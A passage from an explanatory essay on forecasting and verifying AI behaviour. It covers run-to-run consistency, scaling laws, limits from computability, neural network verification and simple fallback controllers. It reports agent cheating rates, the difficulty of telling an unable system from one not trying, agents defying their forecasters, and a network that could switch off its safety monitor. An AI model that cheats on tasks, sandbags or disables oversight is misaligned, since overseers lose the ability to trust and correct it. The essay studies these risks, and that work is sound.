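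The table compares their estimates with what the simple model of independent errors predicts from the accuracy on a single try:

| Model | One try correct | 16 correct, if errors were independent | 16 correct, estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 11% | 56.8% |
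| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Every model was less reliable over 16 tries than a single try would suggest, but much more reliable than the simple model predicts, because errors cluster on particular prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100 per cent came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and about half from prompts that it sometimes got right. The first half is bias, which a developer can discover by testing the prompt once.

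When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its 16-try score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on tasks that depend on vision. Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers. A model that has misread a picture is unlikely to correct the mistake by reasoning for longer.

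These scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The scores also can't show that models are less consistent than people, because the human testers, who got 90.8 per cent of the original prompts right, tried each prompt only once.

Agents have more opportunities to be inconsistent because they choose a series of actions. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Rabanser and colleagues from earlier in 2026, which found that agents' consistency from run to run had improved more slowly than their accuracy. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examined agents that use software tools, with the temperature set to zero. Longer sequences of actions were harder to reproduce, and length accounted for about two thirds of the variation in reproducibility. But harder tasks also take more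 actions, so we can't tell from this correlation whether length or difficulty was responsible.

### Cheating rates and the limits of hardware

Consistency also matters for behaviour that developers want to prevent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

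Limited computation could cause some cheating. If the honest method takes more steps than an agent has left, a shortcut may be the only way to get a passing result. But all five models have limited budgets, and their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80. Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for speed, so a smaller budget may explain part of its high rate. A smaller budget can't easily explain why Gemini 4 Neon cheated about twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 while being more consistent on the easy questions.

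The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the differences in consistency between models either. GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer on those questions and had the highest 16-try score. Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 13,775 and scored 68.9 per cent. Companies count tokens differently and their models differ in size, so token counts don't measure total computation. Still, they make it unlikely that a common limit on computation determines how reliable a model is. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation, particularly for cheating, because training can reward or penalise shortcuts.

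A model's cheating rate lets us predict how often it will cheat over many runs, even when nobody can foresee what it will do in a single run. The assumption that GPT-6.2 Astra won't cheat in a given run of these scenarios will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A single run of Grok 4.7 is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss, but a firm using it can confidently expect cheating in about half of a thousand such runs. The rates may be quite different for work unlike the 25 scenarios.

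### Forecasting loss

The most successful forecasts about language models concern loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of L means that the model gives the correct token a (geometric) average probability of e^(−L). Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers use larger models and more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known example in 2022:

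L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, or an average probability of 14.4 per cent. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers it only to 1.75, so the returns diminish, but in a regular way.

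Developers have used such curves to forecast the results of expensive training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

However, this regularity depends on the training method, so a scaling law can remain accurate for one method and still fail to predict what a company will achieve after it finds a better one. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its successive models predict its own code. METR calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, and anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the new models.

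### The dispute over sudden abilities

Even an accurate forecast of loss doesn't reveal what a model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these new abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit number and gives no credit unless every digit is correct. If errors in the digits are independent, steady improvement on each digit produces a steep rise in the score:

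| Accuracy per digit | Whole number correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must complete many steps. A researcher who scores individual digits can foresee improvement that barely shows at first when only whole numbers are scored.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying skill. But a user who needs every digit of a product to be right still sees a sudden change, and a forecaster can anticipate it only by knowing which gradual measure to track. That is easy for multiplication, but for an ability such as finding weaknesses in secure software, developers may not know which smaller skills matter until a model has succeeded. Trends can also reverse. OpenAI reported that among earlier models, larger ones did worse on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging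 whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 did well.

### Forecasting success on a single task

Someone about to give a model a task wants to know whether it will succeed this time, and they can't learn that from an average score. In 2023, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out a research programme called Predictable AI, which treats such forecasts as a goal in their own right. They argued that developers should prioritise predictability over performance.

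One way to forecast a model's success is to train a second program, called an assessor, on records of the questions the model got right and wrong. The assessor then estimates the probability of success on a new question before the model receives it. PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark, scores a model and its assessor as a pair. It measures how many questions the pair must reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit.

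For example, suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If its assessor accepts 500 questions and the model gets 450 of them right, the pair is 90 per cent accurate on half the questions. A more capable model that gets 800 right may be less useful if its assessor can't predict which 200 it will get wrong.

Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also developed ADeLe, which rates each question on 18 scales that people can understand, such as how much attention, reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. The results of past tests show how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, and a prediction program combines these patterns to forecast success on new questions. In 2025 Microsoft, which took part in the work, reported that these forecasts were about 88 per cent accurate for models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

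How good a forecaster's accuracy is depends on the mix of questions. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of them, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 80 per cent of the time without using any program. Forecasts are also less accurate when questions come from an unfamiliar kind of test, which is when users need them most.

How hard people find a task is a poor substitute for these tools in predicting whether a model will succeed. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people got wrong more often, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. A manager who gives a model only work that seems easy may therefore choose tasks it is likely to fail.

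The same study suggests a limit to forecasts based on general demands. The four prompts in a family require the same skill and are about equally difficult, but a model that failed one of them was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had just one. A forecaster who rates all four prompts alike can't tell which one a model will fail.

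However, different models often failed on the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Other models' results on a prompt may predict a model's success better than its own record on similar prompts, but no such results exist for a new request.

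## What it costs to predict a system from outside

A forecaster with no useful record of a system's past behaviour can still try to predict what it will do from its design. That takes computation, which is limited for forecasters too. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect. According to the argument from resource constraints, a machine is unpredictable because its own computation is limited. But when the forecaster is the one short of computation, a more limited machine may be easier to predict.

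### Predicting a stronger mind

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gave a short proof that nobody can predict every decision of a machine smarter than any person. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the machine, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is smarter than any person. Yampolskiy links this to Vinge's principle, which says that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. People who design an agent more intelligent than themselves therefore have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

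The proof doesn't account for how long a prediction takes or what tools the predictor has. The chess computer Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions per second. A person could in principle do the same calculations on paper, but at one position a minute, one second of Deep Blue's search would take 380 years, so the prediction would be correct but far too late. With a second copy of a deterministic chess engine, even a beginner could predict the engine's next move in time. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, acknowledge that the proof doesn't define superhuman intelligence or rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough to be useful.

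It also leaves outcome prediction untouched. Under the Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An engine rated 400 points above its opponent should score 91 per cent, and one rated 1,200 points above should score 99.9 per cent. An amateur who faces the second engine can't write down its moves beforehand, but can be almost certain of losing.

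Yampolskiy says that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, and that it did win. But it lost its first match against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, and won the second in 1997 by only 3.5 points to 2.5. When the two sides are about equally strong, an observer cannot predict the moves or the result. Muehlhauser's reply to Wang therefore requires a machine with ample resources.

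The forecaster also has to know the system's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on AI risk, argue that assuming the goal is known assumes most of what the forecaster wants to find out. If a system's "goal" is only a summary of how it tends to behave, the forecaster must already know how it behaves. If the system acquired the goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor if someone gave it red paint. A goal written directly into the program would solve the problem, but the most capable systems don't have one.

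The charge of circularity is too strong. If a friend has ordered fish on every visit to a restaurant, it isn't circular to expect her to order it again. But such a prediction is statistical, and it is least reliable in new circumstances, such as the first time a robot gets hold of some paint. Chess engines are an easy case because their programmers wrote the rules for winning into them.

### An observer who can't see enough

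In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, the mathematician Patrizio Frosini (2008) reached a conclusion similar to Yampolskiy's by counting. He imagined a world that is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. An observer watches an entity in this world but can distinguish only a limited number of states of the entity and of its environment. Frosini calls the entity contradictory if it twice appears to be in the same state and the same environment but does different things next. He measures its intelligence by how many steps it survives.

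Suppose an observer can distinguish three states of a robot and four states of the room around it, which makes 12 combinations. If the robot lasts for 14 steps, at least one combination must occur twice. If each combination always led to the same next one, the robot's history would loop and the robot would last forever. Frosini assumes that it doesn't last forever, and that the room always changes in the same way after the same combination. The robot must therefore have reacted differently to circumstances that looked the same to the observer. He concludes that any sufficiently intelligent entity must appear contradictory to an observer with limited powers.

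The proof works equally well for an egg timer with no visible dial, which an observer can see only as "ticking" or "stopped". For three minutes, ticking is followed by more ticking, and then it is followed by stopping. The timer is therefore contradictory by this definition, yet anyone who counts the seconds can predict when it will stop. Frosini replies to examples like this that intelligence depends on choosing a suitable observer and a suitable test. But the proof uses only the length of the entity's life, so it shows that a long-lived entity will behave unexpectedly to an observer who doesn't record enough of its past.

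An observer can keep better records without much memory. Twenty bits provide enough distinguishable states to tell a million moments apart. The proof then no longer applies, but good forecasts also require recording the details that matter. Someone who asks NARS the same question on a busy day and on a quiet day may see a contradiction in its answers, while an engineer who can read its memory can see why they differ.

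Even when the proof applies, it guarantees only that the entity will contradict one prediction in its lifetime. An observer could predict every other step correctly. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting outcomes. The observer of the egg timer may not know when it will stop, but can be sure that it will.

### Questions that no program can always answer

More computation would help with all these problems, but for some questions about programs, no amount is enough. The best known is the halting problem, determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

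Suppose a program called Checker could correctly predict, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which runs Checker on Contrary's own code. Contrary then runs forever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and stops at once if Checker predicts that it will run forever. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no program can predict this correctly for every program.

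In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program ever prints a rude word. To find out whether a silent program stops, they could write a new program that runs the silent one and then prints a rude word. The new program prints the word only if the silent one stops, so the test would solve the halting problem.

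Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same construction but replaced rude words with harm to people. They concluded that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will cause harm. They think the best achievable test would have a small but positive error rate.

Those errors need not be dangerous. A cautious test could approve only the programs it proves harmless and reject the rest. It would never approve a harmful program if its definition of harm is right, but it would also reject some harmless ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) examines this kind of limit.

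A developer also doesn't need a test that works for all programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator, yet companies make reliable calculators. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, likewise holds that the result doesn't rule out practical work on safety. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply, arguing that methods for restricted programs would be useless for a superintelligence, which has to take in the state of the whole world. That is a reason to expect difficulty, but it goes beyond what they proved.

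Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a hard case, the busy beaver, shows that individual questions can have answers even when the general one doesn't. A busy beaver is a very simple program that runs the longest before stopping, or writes the most symbols, among all programs of the same size. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that nobody had been able to determine whether about 40 programs with five internal states ever stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases, proving that among the roughly 17 trillion programs of this size, those that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps.

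### Machines that have to stop

The halting problem is trivial for a machine that must stop within a fixed time, because it always stops. Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply, since its proof relies on programs that might run forever. If the machine also takes inputs of limited length, a forecaster who has a way to check each output can in principle answer any question about the machine's behaviour by trying every input.

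Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this to neural networks in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A standard network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. Given a program that checks whether each output is acceptable, a forecaster could run the network on every input and find out whether it ever misbehaves. The question is therefore decidable, meaning that some method always gives the right answer, but the method may take far too long.

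Consider a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and suppose that a computer could test a billion prompts per second:

| Length of prompt | Possible prompts | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | 35 hours |
| 4 tokens | 6 billion billion | 200 years |
| 5 tokens | 300,000 billion billion | 10 million years |
| 100 tokens | about 10^470 | about 10^453 years |

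The last figure comes from multiplying 50,000 by itself 100 times. A hundred tokens is a short paragraph. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Even if each test took only one operation, that would be enough to test every prompt of 25 tokens but not every prompt of 26.

Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of possible inputs to something like 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. But 80 bits is only about five tokens, and a million computers, each testing a billion inputs per second, would still need 38 years to test them all. Forecasters who want a guarantee for longer inputs have to use the network's structure to rule out many inputs at once, as methods for verifying neural networks do.

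Testing a random sample takes much less computation than testing every prompt. If three million randomly chosen prompts cause no failures, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a million prompts of that kind. That rate could still mean up to 10^464 failures among 10^470 possible prompts, and an attacker needs to find only one. A forecaster who already knows which prompt the model will receive can predict the response by running an identical copy once, provided the run is repeatable.

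A machine that always stops can also become part of a system that doesn't. The software around a language model cuts off each reply after a set number of tokens, but an agent calls the model again and again, and may go on doing so indefinitely. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. They also describe a penalty for time, in which the agent's score for reaching state s at time t is

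U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R is the reward and C is a penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. If no reward is above 100 and the penalty after t minutes is e^(0.1t), carrying on is never worthwhile after 46 minutes. The penalty stops only an agent that tries to maximise U, which a trained model might not do, while the counter works whatever the agent is trying to do.

### An agent that predicts its predictor

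Turing's argument has a version for limited computation, the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Let f(n) and g(n) be ordinary time limits, such as n² and n³ steps, for an input of length n. The standard modern form of the theorem is that if g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), some yes-or-no problems can be solved within g(n) steps but not within f(n).

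The proof constructs a program with the larger time limit. It reads the code of any program with the smaller limit, runs that program on the same input, and gives the opposite answer. The extra factor of log f(n) covers the time needed to run one program inside another. Any program with the smaller limit mispredicts at least one of the constructed program's answers, on an input that contains its own code. The theorem doesn't establish how often such a program would be wrong on other inputs.

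An agent with enough computation could make a forecaster's prediction false. Suppose a forecaster's program takes a million steps to predict whether an agent will turn left or right. If the agent has the program and can take three million steps, it can run the program, see the prediction and turn the other way. An agent limited to 100,000 steps couldn't finish running the program, so it wouldn't learn the prediction unless it found a faster way to compute it. But the forecaster could run a copy of that agent for 100,000 steps and see which way it turned.

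In this contest, a small budget makes the agent easier to predict, which is the opposite of what the argument from resource constraints suggests. A larger budget for the forecaster has the same effect. A forecaster who can take ten million steps can run the agent's entire calculation, including its simulation of the first forecaster. The agent could defy this new forecaster only if it had a still larger budget.

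Limited computation doesn't make an agent predictable. An agent could use very little computation to choose its actions with a simple pseudorandom generator and a secret 128-bit seed, and an outsider who had to guess the seed would face about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. An agent can also defy an announced forecast without extra computation. For example, someone told that she will order tea can order coffee. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a related result, that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose members know the computer's forecasting program.

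Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use self-prediction to argue that no simple method can tell whether a highly intelligent system will be safe. If such a method existed, the system could use it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation without deliberating. They find it intuitively implausible that any system could do this. But they accept that an outside observer with much more computation might predict what someone will decide to have for dinner.

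The argument from resource constraints works better against predicting a system's exact outputs than against guaranteeing that they have some property. A shopper whose card has a £100 limit knows she won't spend more than that on it, but she still has to decide what to buy. A safety check could work the same way if it relied on limits to what the system can do rather than on what it will conclude.

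Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, sketches a proof that no agent can calculate, for every environment where small errors grow quickly, how long its own forecasts will stay accurate. An agent can still estimate this for any particular environment from experience, as weather services do when they compare old forecasts with what happened.

### Contests and caps on computation

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* models the contest between an agent and its forecaster as a repeated game. In each round, an evader chooses 0 or 1 and a predictor tries to guess the choice. Both can see all of the other's earlier moves. Hibbard proved that, for any computable time limit, some predictor eventually guesses every move of every evader that keeps to the limit, and some evader eventually escapes every predictor that keeps to it.

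After n rounds, the winning predictor runs every evader program of up to n bits for the permitted time. It discards the programs that don't match the evader's moves so far and copies the next move of the first one left on its list. Like AIXItl, this predictor is far too slow to use, so the proof shows that an overwhelming computational advantage is enough to win, but it doesn't show that a small advantage is enough.

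A modest advantage in memory can matter. Suppose an evader repeats the sequence 00010111. A predictor with a table of eight entries, one for each possible sequence of three previous digits, can predict every digit, because each is always followed by the same digit. A predictor with only four entries, one for each pair of previous digits, will be right exactly half the time whatever its table contains, because each pair is followed equally often by zero and by one.

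Hibbard tested players with tables like these in computer experiments. The winner of each round got a larger table and the loser a smaller one. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the memory and kept it. Much of this follows from the design, since winning made further wins easier. More frequent random moves made the contest stable, because neither player could learn to predict them. A player who makes truly random choices wins half the rounds against any opponent, but an opponent with enough computation can learn to predict pseudorandom choices.

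If computation determines who can predict whom, limiting a machine's computation might help people stay in control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, proposes working out the most a system could do with a given amount of computation. Designers could then cap AI systems' computation at a level that kept the systems useful but left people with enough control.

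Some caps of this kind are easy to calculate. A program that reads one word per step and must stop after a million steps can't read an archive of a billion words. Showing that a program can't find a weakness in a bank's software is much harder, because it requires proving that no method could find one within the step limit. A cap that works this year may fail next year if somebody finds a more efficient method. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* says that no satisfactory theory of limited reasoners exists. It discusses one promising model, the logical inductor, whose beliefs come closer to obeying the laws of probability the longer it runs, but says that the model gives no upper limits on ability.

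Better estimates of ability would also help forecasters interpret failures. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* compares two law students who fail an exam. One reads slowly and has a poor memory, so he probably tried and couldn't pass. The other reads fast and remembers everything, so she probably didn't care. The same result supports opposite forecasts of what each would do with more time. Similarly, an evaluator who sees an AI system fail a test can't tell from the failure alone whether the system was unable to pass or wasn't trying to.

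### Computational irreducibility

So far, the surest way to predict a system has been to run a copy of it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes cannot be predicted in any better way. He called a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result, so that a forecaster has to work through every step.

Rule 90, one of the simplest cellular automata, can sometimes be predicted without simulating every step. It consists of a row of black and white cells, and at each step a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the step before, and white otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, simulating 1,024 steps takes about a million cell updates. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, only two cells are black, and their distance from the starting cell equals the number of steps. The row after 1,024 steps therefore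 has one black cell 1,024 places to the left of the start and another 1,024 places to the right.

Rule 30 looks almost as simple. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell copies its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that neighbour's colour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks largely random, and Wolfram proposed it as an example of irreducibility.

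Irreducibility limits how few steps a forecaster can take, but a forecaster with a computer ten times faster than the system can run the same steps and finish first. As with NARS, this helps only if the forecaster knows the starting state and all the inputs.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that designers shouldn't expect to calculate an intelligent machine's behaviour from its mechanisms. In complex systems, the behaviour of the whole may be practically impossible to derive from the rules that the parts follow, and intelligence probably requires some complexity of this kind. Loosemore recommended that researchers instead run systematic experiments, varying the mechanisms and observing what the whole system does. His argument, like Legg's limit on proofs, doesn't rule out statistical prediction.

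*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. But a system that can run irreducible processes may also do many things that are easy to predict. For example, a phone can run the cellular automaton Rule 30 and still sound its alarm at the set time.

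### Coarse descriptions

A process that is irreducible in detail can still be predictable at a coarser level. Yampolskiy reports that the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found this in some cellular automata that seemed to have no shortcuts. They constructed simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale details.

This method is called coarse-graining. Let x be the detailed state of a system, f(x) its detailed state after some number of steps, and P(x) a summary of x. The summary is good enough for exact forecasts if there is a rule g for which

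P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

Summarising the state and then applying the simple rule gives the same result as running the full system and then summarising. Suppose a machine uses a very complicated procedure to shuffle hearts in one tray and spades in another. A forecaster may have to follow every step to predict which heart will be on top, but can predict the suit of the top card in each tray using only a summary of which tray holds which suit and the rule that this never changes.

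*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of fluids, whose flow engineers can predict from a few bulk properties without following each molecule. Economists similarly use unemployment and interest rates to forecast recessions, though less reliably. The question for language models is whether any small set of variables can predict their behaviour in the same way.

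Scaling laws forecast a model's average performance, measured as loss, from just two variables. The prospects are worse for predicting individual answers. Krakauer and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a faithful account of how a model produces even a simple response seems to need an enormous diagram of causes.

A coarse description of a system can also leave out what a forecaster needs to know. A bank that gives a model access to its records may predict well how many customer questions the model will answer correctly. To find out whether some unusual message could make the model reveal a password, the bank needs a description that retains information about the password. Being able to predict average accuracy is no evidence that a simple description of that kind exists.

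## Designs that guarantee properties, and their price

A designer can sometimes guarantee a property of a machine's behaviour without being able to predict the behaviour itself. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gave the example of a machine whose goal is to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The machine is certain to fail, however it works, because the construction is mathematically impossible.

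Kornai hoped to bind machines to moral behaviour in a similar way, by turning an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth into a formal proof. Gewirth argued that any agent that acts on purpose and reasons consistently must respect the freedom and well-being of others. But a machine can ignore a moral theorem and do harm, whereas it can't square a circle even if it ignores the theorem that rules this out. Kornai acknowledged that people live with contradictions all the time. Most useful guarantees therefore have to come from the machine's design, and they require more computation or limit what the machine can do.

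### Proving a property of a neural network

Neural network verification means proving that every input within some range leads to an acceptable output. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. One property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

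In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of these networks. They also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete in general for networks made of ReLUs, the most common type of neuron in such work. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. NP-complete means that finding a violation is NP-hard, but confirming one is quick.

The difficulty arises because a network can contain a logical puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that each have one input between 0 and 1 for every variable in a logical formula. Half of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the other half rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. The network violates its property exactly when some combination of true and false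 values satisfies the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 500 conditions needs only 700 hidden neurons, but its variables have about 1.3 × 10^30 possible combinations of values.

Verification programs calculate bounds on a network's output to avoid checking every case. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the network's output is A − B, which is always zero. A program that tracks only the range of each neuron can only bound the output between −1 and 1. To prove that the output stays below 0.3, it can split the input range into quarters. Within each quarter, A and B can differ by at most 0.25, so the output stays below 0.3. With 30 inputs, however, splitting every range into quarters would produce about a billion billion cases. The best programs use tighter bounds and split only where it helps, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

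The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, appeared in only 18 of more than 3,600 problems, and some of those concerned changes to just a few pixels. Language models are transformers, which are so hard to verify that the transformer benchmark used shallow, narrow networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from 2024, has over five million times as many.

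Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained in this way. For each of 10,000 images, a program had 1,000 seconds to prove that no change of every pixel within a set limit would make the classifier give a wrong label. The limit is a fraction of the full range from black to white:

| Images | Limit | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for all permitted changes | No verdict in time |
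|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right, so even the smaller limit in the table greatly reduces accuracy. A wider version of the first network got 85.4 per cent of unaltered images right, but the verification program could prove only 60.3 per cent stable and ran out of time on 14.3 per cent. The wider network may be the more robust of the two, but this is unknown because the program had too little time. Across six networks, the unresolved cases took about 35 days of computing.

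These proofs cover small changes to particular images, so they don't guarantee anything about a new photograph. Another benchmark concerns controllers for simple physical systems and requires a proof that covers every state the system can be in. Those systems have two to six variables, and the controller networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

A small verified network can also act as a filter for a large unverified one. In one benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons uses them to detect, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The aim is to prove that the filter correctly classifies every point in a box containing many rewordings of the same question. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

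Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof can fail on real hardware.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

If two programs in the competition disagree about a network, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. The organisers then run the network once on that input, so they don't need to trust the program or know how it found the input.

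The same approach works for any task where finding an answer is hard but checking it is easy. In the computer-checked proofs of 2026, an AI model searches for a proof by methods that nobody can predict in detail. It then writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step follows from the rules. Heuristics, random sampling and rounding errors may affect which proof the model finds, but they can't make the checker accept an invalid proof. For example, anyone with the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that L = BPL can confirm the result on an ordinary computer.

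This guarantee used to take a lot of human work. Kornai gives the example of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a 1963 result about symmetry. Two mathematicians proved it in about two years, but 15 people, many of them part-time, took six years to write a version that a computer could check, which ran to about 170,000 lines. OpenAI released the Lean version of its L = BPL proof in the same month as the proof itself.

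A checker also makes unreliable models more useful. If a model gives the correct answer only 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among many attempts usually fails. With a perfect checker, one correct attempt is enough, and ten independent attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one. If all ten fail, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

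People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a definition in it is wrong, the computer may have verified a proof of something else. Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

Many tasks have no such checker. Anyone can check a courier's claim to have a route under 90 kilometres by adding up the distances, but there is no known quick way to check, for every map, a claim that no shorter route exists. A doctor may have to wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is fair. Programmers can prove that software meets a formal specification, but most software doesn't have a complete one, so they rely on tests that cover only some cases.

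Checking also has to happen before the answer has any effect, because an agent can't take back an email it has sent the way a mathematician can throw away a failed proof.

### A simple controller in reserve

Machines that act in the physical world can have a second controller that takes over before the first does damage. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had an advanced flight controller and a simpler one based on the well-tested control rules of the 747. Engineers only have to verify the simple controller and the monitor that decides when to switch to it.

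Suppose a neural network steers a delivery robot at up to 4 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From top speed, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. A monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle every half second, and the robot can travel up to 2 metres between measurements. If the monitor applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is less than 6 metres away, the robot will never hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does.

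This guarantee takes almost no computation, but it has several conditions:

- The sensors must detect every obstacle in time.
- The brakes must work as well as the engineers assumed.
- The network must have no way of switching off the monitor or the brakes.
- Stopping must be safe.

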